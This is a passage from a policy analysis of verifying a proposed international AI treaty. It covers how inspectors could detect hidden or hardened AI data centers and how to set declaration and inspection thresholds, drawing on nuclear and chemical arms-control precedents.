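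Undeclared chips may also be inside a declared site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers chips that operators mix in with declared ones, keep in areas that supposedly contain none, or put in secret rooms. It recommends searching for undeclared items and checking the building against its plans. Under a limit on hardening, inspectors should look especially for a protected basement beneath an ordinary surface hall.

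### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how smaller data centers show weaker outward signs. Cooling equipment is the most useful sign. Their figures are based on H100 chips that use about one kilowatt each.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
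| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small outdoor condensers | A large share of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble equipment found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

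Electricity use also reveals less as sites get smaller. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to a utility, though some factories and cryptocurrency mines have one too. A 1-megawatt load could belong to a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. A 100-kilowatt load could belong to any of millions of American businesses.

The main test of these ideas is a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them.

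Four misses are weak evidence for a lower limit. A program that could recognize half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. None of the four sites was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about that range, where the limit may well lie. The paper says that its figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 are.

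Other researchers have mostly looked for much bigger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no clear signature. Large sites also vary in what satellites can see. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates the substation may be too. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some data centers are too obscure for it to find, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power.

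Outsiders can nevertheless study large Chinese sites that nobody has disguised. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so Horinger has roughly 78,000, below the suggested threshold for the full limit on hardening.

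More efficient chips will make undeclared sites harder to detect, because satellites detect heat and equipment rather than computing power. With Nvidia's GB200 racks, 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 6.7 megawatts, already in the untested range. If performance per watt keeps rising by a factor of 1.6 a year, a 10-megawatt site will hold 100,000 H100-equivalents by about 2029 or 2030. A site large enough for the full limit could then be as inconspicuous as one with 10,000 H100s.

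### What deliberate hiding changes

All the figures above assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. A state that is trying to hide one can generate its own electricity, so that a search of utility records would not find it, and can close its airspace to foreign aircraft. It can also keep the training network off the internet, and the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building anyway. Seismic and acoustic sensors might pick up the pumps and fans of an underground hall, but somebody has to place them nearby, and the owner can dampen the vibration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel.

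Koopmanschap and Barten therefore conclude that they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide, but they give no probability and describe their treatment of deliberate concealment as very uncertain. They also do not cover legal and commercial obstacles, or how two rivals would check each other's enforcement.

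The people involved in a hidden site may reveal it, as they might a false declaration, and so may its suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, but it also says that even inspectors would probably struggle with sites whose staff keep secrets well.

### Chips without a known address

Another way to look for hidden sites is to check for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of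 the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is loose, since a million H100s would fill ten sites at the threshold for the full limit. It also counts only chips whose owner is unknown, and a known owner may still have chips in an unknown place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are or how they are used, and it assigns rented chips to the cloud company instead of the laboratory that trains on them. A government could requisition chips from a well-known company and move them into a hidden hall without changing the total of untraced chips.

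China's entry is the least informative for this purpose. It covers chips that Epoch AI infers went to Chinese companies, including nearly all of Huawei's, but not smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Some of these are probably also among the chips with no known owner elsewhere, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Even 100,000 H100s could fill a site large enough for the full limit to apply.

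The problem of undeclared sites would shrink if the parties began tracking every new chip from the factory. Chips already in circulation would remain untraced, but they would wear out and fall behind newer ones. A hidden stock of a million H100s would rival the largest site of 2026, but within a few years it would matter far less to a state that mainly fears being overtaken.

### Setting the threshold where evidence runs out

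A threshold below what outsiders can detect binds only honest parties. Suppose the treaty banned burying any site above 1,000 H100-equivalents. Companies in a country with a free press and independent courts would mostly comply, because employees, journalists and competitors might expose them, but a secretive government could ignore the rule at little risk. In AI Frontiers, Arnold argues that closed political systems can watch and restrict people far more than open ones, which would make the burden uneven. If the threshold is too high, the treaty may allow a party to bury a site that everyone can see and that rivals have reason to fear.

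No single threshold avoids both problems, but concealment and hardening can have different thresholds. If both were lawful below 100,000 H100-equivalents, a state could hide a hall with 60,000 and comply. Its rival would see a sealed building with disguised cooling and could not tell whether it held 60,000 or 120,000. The ban on concealment should therefore start at about 10,000, the suggested threshold for declarations. Burial and missile defense could remain lawful up to 100,000, because both sides could then see and measure the halls between the two thresholds.

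It would be a mistake to rely for safety on a declaration rule that outsiders cannot fully enforce, but the rule still has some value. If a defector reveals a hidden site with 5,000 chips that should have been declared, the site is immediately a violation, without any need to establish its purpose. The rule would also require each government to search its own territory, where it can demand sales records and question technicians.

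Dividing a project into small sites also leaves a risk of discovery. If a rival has an independent 20 percent chance of finding each of ten hidden sites in a given year, the probability that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. In practice the chances are linked, because the same disguise may protect all ten sites, or a single engineer may reveal them all. Still, a state that wants to keep a large project entirely secret has a reason to use fewer sites, which would have to be larger and therefore easier to see.

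### How many inspections are enough?

Negotiators faced a similar question in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept and how much spying it would tolerate in return, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.

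Scher and colleagues propose at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The chance of finding a hidden site depends on how many places look suspicious. Suppose a country has 100 suspicious buildings, one of which hides a covered site. If inspectors choose at random and never repeat a visit, 20 inspections a year give a 20 percent chance of finding it in the first year and a 60 percent chance within three years. Seven a year would give a 21 percent chance within three years, and three a year would give 9 percent. If better intelligence cut the list to 25 buildings, 20 inspections would give an 80 percent chance in the first year.

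So better satellites and a full register could help more than a long argument over the quota, and they would make a modest quota easier to accept. But Daley warns that such improvements can backfire, because analysis that finds more violations also reveals more secrets, and domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand still more access. The problem may be slightly milder for a limit on hardening than for Daley's example, an agreement to declare large training runs. Part of what inspectors would learn, such as the thickness of a roof, is what the treaty intends the other side to know. Inspectors would not need to see models or training records to confirm that a hall is too large and too deep.

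The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests. Negotiators of an AI treaty might be tempted to leave out military bases, where inspections are hardest to arrange.

### Cover inside military and industrial sites

In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex southwest of Beijing on about 1,500 acres, at least ten times the area of the Pentagon. Satellite images showed deep excavations. American officials, who have access to more information than the public, believed the complex would become a wartime command center, but this is an inference. No public evidence suggests that the complex will hold a large AI cluster, so any claim that it will is speculation.

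The case matters for a treaty because nobody could settle the question from the images. A wartime headquarters has its own generators, cooling and communications, and a cluster with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add perhaps 70 megawatts of power demand, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies may not be able to see what happens inside military facilities. In one documented case, Iran put a disputed facility, Fordow, under military protection by building it on a Revolutionary Guards base. Foreign intelligence agencies discovered Fordow before it began operating, so such cover can fail, although the public learns only of the cases in which it did.

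A treaty could limit the capacity of a base without opening its buildings to inspectors. The 10-megawatt cap on power and cooling suggested earlier for old command posts could apply to everything underground on a base, including halls that nobody has declared. Inspectors could check the cap from the base's gates, a method adapted from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. That treaty let inspectors stay at the gates of certain former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could not enter the factories, but they weighed and sometimes X-rayed departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. At a military base, inspectors would look at what comes in, especially large transformers and chillers, which are hard to disguise.

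Neither army is likely to want foreign inspectors at the gates of its wartime headquarters. The parties might agree to gate checks only at new underground complexes and monitor the old ones by satellite. This would leave a gap, but a smaller one than a general exemption for military sites.

Civilian cover may be easier to arrange. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider an ordinary industrial building the simplest disguise, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there. This is an untested judgment, and there is no publicly known case of a state hiding a large AI cluster in a factory. Such a building is less of a concern for a limit on hardening, because a rival that finds it can disable it as easily as any other factory. The treaty should still forbid the disguise, since a rival cannot disable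 a site it does not know about. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter and every other plant with a comparable power supply, which is feasible because there are few of them.

### Sites in other countries

A treaty between the United States and China would not by itself give inspectors any rights in Malaysia, where DayOne has a large AI campus at Nusajaya, Johor. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, which covers 96 large AI sites, ranks the campus fifth in the world by the power its computers can draw, at 473 megawatts. If the limit applied only within the two countries' borders, a company could put its most protected site outside them.

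The treaty could require each party to declare large sites on its territory and any large sites elsewhere that its companies own, operate or have rights to use. If both parties reported the same site, inspectors could compare the two reports. If the Emirati government buries part of the campus near Abu Dhabi, American companies that use the campus would have to choose between using the buried halls and complying with the treaty.

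Inspectors would also need the host country's consent. This problem arose under the INF Treaty because the United States had missile bases in five European countries that were not parties to it. Those countries signed a separate agreement that admitted Soviet inspectors to the bases. Malaysia or the Emirates might accept similar terms in return for a reliable supply of chips. Customs records would help the parties identify which countries to examine more closely. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of where AI chips go, based partly on such records. If a country imported many more chips than its declared sites could hold, the parties would have reason to ask where the rest were.

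### Sites at sea

The Chemical Weapons Convention extends its inspections beyond national territory to "any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of a party. An AI treaty should use the same wording, because it would cover ships, seabed installations and satellites.

Underwater data centers already exist on a small scale. Microsoft tested sealed steel capsules on the seabed and ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial modules off Hainan, and in May 2026 it opened a partly submerged site near Shanghai that draws 2.3 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate that a state trying to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 capsules, spread over roughly 2 to 9 hectares of seabed.

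Power and cooling would be manageable in a sealed capsule, but repairs would not. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix these faults by replugging a cable or cleaning a connector, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, at high cost and with long delays.

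Once such a site was running, outsiders would have trouble finding it. At a depth of about 35 meters, a current faster than 0.17 meters per second would disperse the heat enough that the warming at the surface couldn't be distinguished from natural variation. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometers away, so they would usually have to be placed inside the other state's territorial waters. Wind farms and ships' generators also make a similar sound.

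Construction is much easier to detect. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay heavy power cables. Few shipyards can build the capsules, and repair ships would have to keep returning. Teague and colleagues conclude that the sea is a less likely hiding place than a mine or a factory, which is convincing as long as training clusters need people to repair them.

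Submerging a cluster would also conceal it more than harden it. The 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines showed that attackers can reach seabed structures and leave doubt about who sent them. The treaty should name submersion alongside burial, so that an owner cannot argue that a rule on buried sites does not cover underwater ones.

### Sites in orbit

Orbital data centers are mostly still at the planning stage, but several large organizations are pursuing them. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) cites SpaceX's application for a constellation of a million satellites and projects by Google, Blue Origin and China's main state-owned space contractor. The Federal Communications Commission has accepted the SpaceX application for review, according to a notice listed in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

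The satellites would be nearly impossible to conceal, because other states can watch the launches and track the orbits. At the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200 racks, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 67 megawatts, which would take about 16 hectares of solar panels at 30 percent efficiency. The owner could more easily hide what the satellites do. States already register space objects with the United Nations and report their general function. A treaty could add each satellite's computing power to that entry and count a whole constellation as one facility.

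Inspectors might be able to check some entries in orbit. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) finds that a limited number of moderately sized inspection craft could check even very large constellations for compliance with that treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. This suggests that a large number of satellites need not rule out inspection, but it doesn't show that such craft could count AI chips, which is a different measurement.

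Orbital computing poses a greater problem for the limit on hardening. A single satellite is fragile, but a rival would have to destroy thousands of them to stop a project, and the debris would threaten its own satellites. Limits on rock cover or missile defense would not change that. If orbital computing ever reached the scale of the largest sites on the ground, the parties would have to cap the total computing power of each constellation or accept that they could not destroy all of it.

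## How would combined tests sort real facilities?

Each test examined so far fails in a different way. A power rating also covers cryptocurrency mines, a chip count misses a bunker until the chips arrive, and a test of purpose can fail because an owner can lie. The parties could therefore use the tests in sequence, starting with an easy one to draw up a long list of sites and then using more demanding ones to shorten it. Governments have supervised the chemical industry this way since 1997.

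### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Manufacturers make plastics with phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under Article II, in the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet.

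If inspectors had only a rule about intentions, they would have to visit every chemical plant in the world, so an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* gives a limit of one tonne a year for them and requires a license to make, hold or trade any amount. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that industry uses in modest quantities, and Schedule 3 contains those it uses in bulk. Owners must declare plants that exceed a certain yearly quantity, and routine inspections usually start at a higher quantity.

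| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Organic chemicals on no schedule | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The figures for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals come from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* and *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*. The figures for other organic chemicals come from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

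Several details would carry over to AI. A Schedule 2 plant counts if it passed the threshold in any of the last three years or expects to pass it in the next, so an owner cannot escape by pausing production. Inspectors decide how often to return by considering both what the plant makes now and how easily the owner could convert it to making weapons. The rules for Schedule 3 plants are lighter. OPCW picks sites at random, gives five days' notice and normally stays no more than 24 hours. Each year, a country's Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants together receive at most three visits plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites, or 20 visits, whichever is lower. In a country with 600 such sites, the average site would have at most a 1 in 30 chance of a visit each year.

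The Chemical Weapons Convention has a known weakness: its strictest checks apply only to chemicals on a schedule. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but they were not added to Schedule 1 until 2019, a year after an attacker used Novichok on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, this was the first update to the convention's chemicals annex. The convention's general rule had always banned such weapons, but Costanzi Research explains that the agents became subject to declarations and inspections only when they were listed. Until then, a laboratory could make a small batch without declaring it.

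Even after the attack, the update took almost 20 months from the first proposal to take effect. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted that proposal on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Russia objected the following April (CBW Events, 2019), but dropped its objection once other states accepted its proposal to list further chemicals. The parties adopted both changes by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020. Over the same period at current rates, the computing power that fits under a fixed power limit would more than double, and the computation used in a leading training run would grow tenfold. Chemical thresholds become outdated much more slowly, because a tonne of precursor makes about as much nerve agent today as it did in 1997.

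### An illustrative scheme for AI sites

The scheme below is an illustration that copies this structure. No government has proposed it, and other numbers would be defensible.

The power test determines which sites an owner must declare. It covers any data center, including a cryptocurrency mine, whose power and cooling could support 7 megawatts of computers, and owners must declare a site once they decide to build it. Seven megawatts can run Nvidia GB200 racks equivalent to about 10,500 H100s, which is close to the smallest size that outsiders can find with any confidence. The ban on concealment would start at the same threshold. Owners would have to declare well over a thousand sites, but most sites would face few other requirements.

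Sites with at least 30,000 H100-equivalents would receive regular inspections. A site of that size would need about two years for a leading training run, and inspectors would already know it well if it grew to 100,000. If the world's leading AI chips were all H100s, they would fill only about 670 such sites. Declared sites with fewer chips would get short random visits, as Schedule 3 plants do, to confirm the count.

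Whether the limit on burial, missile defense and the other listed acts applies to a site depends on a finding about the site's purpose or capability. If a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, or the power and cooling for them (about 67 megawatts), the parties would presume that the limit applies. An owner who wanted to bury such a site would have to persuade inspectors, before digging, that the site did not develop frontier models and that converting it to do so would take at least six months. For sites below 100,000 H100-equivalents, the accuser would bear the burden of proof and would need evidence such as contracts, job records or a whistleblower's account. An owner who refused inspection would lose that protection.

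This finding is the weakest part of the scheme. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. No comparable instrument can show that an AI system will cause harm. The finding should therefore depend as much as possible on conversion time, which engineers can estimate from the cooling, the cabling and the number of customers the owner would have to move.

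### Six sites

The table applies each test alone, and then the combined scheme, to six hypothetical sites. When each test is used alone, the power limit is 100 megawatts per site, the chip limit is 100,000 installed H100-equivalents per site, and the purpose test relies on the owner's declaration. Suppose the training campus and the ten linked halls serve strategic projects, while the cloud region and the colocation site are ordinary businesses. The cloud region has 40,000 H100-equivalents among its ordinary servers. The cryptocurrency mine has no AI chips yet, and no outsider knows what the classified site does.

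| Site | Power alone | Chip count alone | Declared purpose alone | Combined scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW training campus | Covered: ten times the limit | Covered: over a million H100-equivalents | Covered if the owner is honest, otherwise under-coverage | Covered: its size creates the presumption, whatever the owner declares |
| 200 MW cloud region, three zones | Over-coverage: most of the power runs ordinary servers | Not covered: 40,000 | Not covered: it serves customers | Not covered if inspectors find that conversion would be slow |
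| 5 MW colocation in a former mine, a few hundred AI chips | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered: too small to declare |
| 30 MW classified underground site | Possible under-coverage: room for 45,000 | Possible under-coverage: nobody can count | Possible under-coverage: nobody can check | Covered if the owner refuses inspection, which is over-coverage if the site is only a command post |
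| 150 MW cryptocurrency mine | Over-coverage: no AI chips | Under-coverage if the owner buries it and then converts it | Under-coverage in the same case | Covered: slight over-coverage until conversion |
| Ten linked 9 MW sites | Under-coverage: each is far below the limit | Under-coverage: 13,500 each | Under-coverage if the owner hides the shared project | Covered: each site is declared, and their common user makes them one facility of 135,000 |

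A lower power limit could also cover the ten linked sites, but at 9 megawatts it would forbid deep burial at well over a thousand data centers, most of them with no strategic importance. Under the combined scheme, their owners would only have to make a declaration and accept an occasional visit.

The cloud region and the mine both have enough power for more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, so both start under the presumption. They differ in how quickly they could convert to AI. The cloud company would have to move thousands of customers and buy another 60,000 H100-equivalents, and a chip-tracking system would reveal the deliveries. The mine's owner has no customers to move and could start installing AI racks as soon as new cooling was ready. These are judgments, and competent engineers might disagree about either site. Wrongly applying the limit to the mine would do little harm, because miners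 mostly use cheap sheds and don't want to bury them.

A mistake about the classified site could do much more harm. With its 45,000 H100-equivalents, the site could complete a leading training run in about 17 months, and it might be one of several linked sites. Its owner could accept an inspection or reduce the site's power and cooling to the 10 megawatts suggested earlier for old command posts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, offers a compromise for sensitive facilities, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The drafters warn that this special treatment could weaken the agreement if other parties considered it unfair. A general might still reject every option, but the combined tests would at least have identified the site as a problem before the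 treaty was signed, whereas the single tests would have missed it.

### Naming sites or operators instead

Negotiators could avoid definitions by listing the covered sites by name. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships that each navy had to scrap, as Scher and colleagues note. A list would suit the largest AI campuses, since there are few of them and both governments know where they are. Every owner would know whether its site was covered, and nobody would have to argue about conversion times.

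Of the six sites, however, only the training campus would be certain to appear on such a list. A state would have no reason to name its classified site or the ten linked halls, and a list cannot cover sites that nobody has planned yet. The naval powers faced the same difficulty with future ships, so they also agreed to limit tonnage and to notify one another when they replaced a vessel. An AI treaty could likewise include a list as an annex, recording what the parties had decided about existing sites such as the mine and the command post, and apply the general tests to everything else.

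A rule could also target particular operators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers of frontier models, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the cutoff as $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue appears in audited accounts and doesn't change when chips improve. A revenue cutoff works for a law that places duties on a company, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents.

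A rule based on the operator's revenue would work badly for a limit on hardening. A government laboratory has no revenue, so the rule would miss the projects that rivals fear most. It would also miss a new company with billions from investors but no product, and an established company could avoid it by putting its training sites in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But it would cover every data center of a cloud company that trains its own frontier models, including the 200-megawatt region and much smaller sites. An operator's record is more useful as evidence. Inspectors deciding what a 60,000-chip site was for could reasonably be more suspicious if its operator had just trained a frontier model.

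### Changing the numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing technical details than for changing principles. According to *Article XV Amendments* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a full amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. A technical change to an annex is approved if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference of the parties decides. Even an unopposed change can take about a year to come into force. The drafters excluded the rules for challenge inspections from the faster procedure so that nobody could weaken them by calling the change technical.

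Scher and colleagues also separate the two, but they give the power to a much smaller group. A technical body proposes new thresholds, and the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council, can each veto them. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general can change the size of a covered cluster immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Amendments to the treaty itself take effect when the council agrees by consensus. Other countries may recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. A review conference meets every three years.

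Three years between reviews is too long for the illustrative scheme. If performance per watt keeps rising by a factor of 1.6 a year, 7 megawatts will support about 43,000 H100-equivalents after three years. In a little over two years, a site could exceed the inspection threshold of 30,000 without having to be declared, so the parties should review the power threshold every year.

The veto is a harder problem because one objection in a council of two blocks a change, whereas in a treaty with nearly 200 parties it sends the change to a conference that can outvote the objector. The automatic yearly reduction suggested earlier for the chip threshold would avoid the veto, and the parties could apply it to the power threshold too. They could require consensus only for changes to provisions that should rarely change, such as the list of limited acts and the right to inspect.

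The emergency power would also need to be narrower, because an operator cannot dig up a buried hall for just 30 days. An emergency change should only suspend new excavation and new air defenses until the council has met.

### Sites that are already hardened

Some sites will be buried or defended before any treaty takes effect, perhaps including part of the campus near Abu Dhabi. Interceptors are easy enough to remove, but a site built under a mountain can't be uncovered. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests a more practical approach, although it was written to make monitoring easier, not to keep sites exposed. It lets large existing data centers stay where they are if their owners can add the necessary monitoring equipment, and otherwise requires the chips to be moved. The parties could similarly leave a buried building alone and regulate what it holds.

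The parties could let the owner run the existing chips until they wear out but forbid it to replace them underground. The exemption would then end by itself within several years, while the owner built a replacement on the surface. As with sites under construction, the parties would list each exempt site by name and fix its capacity on the day of signing. American owners might demand compensation. Scher and colleagues mention the Fifth Amendment, which requires the US government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A company that lost the use of a new underground hall would probably test whether the amendment applied.

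The empty halls could have another use. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes a procedure for converting former weapons factories to permitted purposes. A state must request permission, and the parties' governing bodies decide whether to grant it and on what conditions. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other plant. The owner of a buried AI site could meet a similar standard by removing the heavy cooling and most of the power supply, then renting out the space for archives or ordinary servers.

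### Settling disputes

Under the draft treaty, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can investigate, order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it can recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes. But because each member has a veto, the United States and China can each block any decision against them.

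Disputes about a building usually concern facts that engineers can measure, such as the depth of a hall or the capacity of its cooling plant. The parties could send these disputes to a panel of three engineers, one from each side and a third whom both accept, and agree in advance to be bound by its findings. The governments would handle disputes about purpose themselves, because neither would let an outsider rule on its intentions.

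The rules that apply while a dispute is pending may matter more than who decides it. The Soviet Union kept building its radar at Krasnoyarsk for four years while the two sides argued. Under an AI treaty, a complaint should halt work on the disputed excavation or air defenses until the panel reports, for perhaps 60 days at most. Other construction should continue, because otherwise a rival could use complaints to slow a competitor. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's estimate of the cost of delay implies that stopping a whole 100-megawatt project for 60 days would cost about $80 million.

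### Does complexity help cheaters?

A state could exploit a scheme with this many numerical limits by staying just within them. It could build halls of 6.9 megawatts, keep a buried site just below the capacity for 100,000 H100-equivalents, or design a cooling system that takes seven months to convert. Each site would comply with the text, but together they might defeat its purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja see the same fragility in tax law. They defend vaguer standards, which can deter because nobody knows exactly how far it is safe to go.

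Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons instead of trying to define a "large" explosion. Both arguments are sound, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that one treaty can use both methods. Its schedules list the chemicals that factories must declare, and its general rule also covers poisons designed to fall outside those lists.

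An AI treaty could add a similar clause, forbidding any arrangement of sites whose main purpose is to protect a strategic project from the limit. A government that found twelve buried 6.9-megawatt halls with a common user could then complain without showing that any hall had crossed a threshold. Such a clause might not prevent violations, since the general rule left no legal excuse for the Skripal poisoning but didn't stop it.

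Tax authorities in many countries issue binding rulings in advance, and the technical body could do the same for builders worried that the general clause is vague. A company would submit its plans and receive a ruling that protected the building as long as the plans were accurate and complete. A state that wanted to exploit a gap would then have to either describe the whole scheme to its rival or build without the ruling's protection against the general clause.
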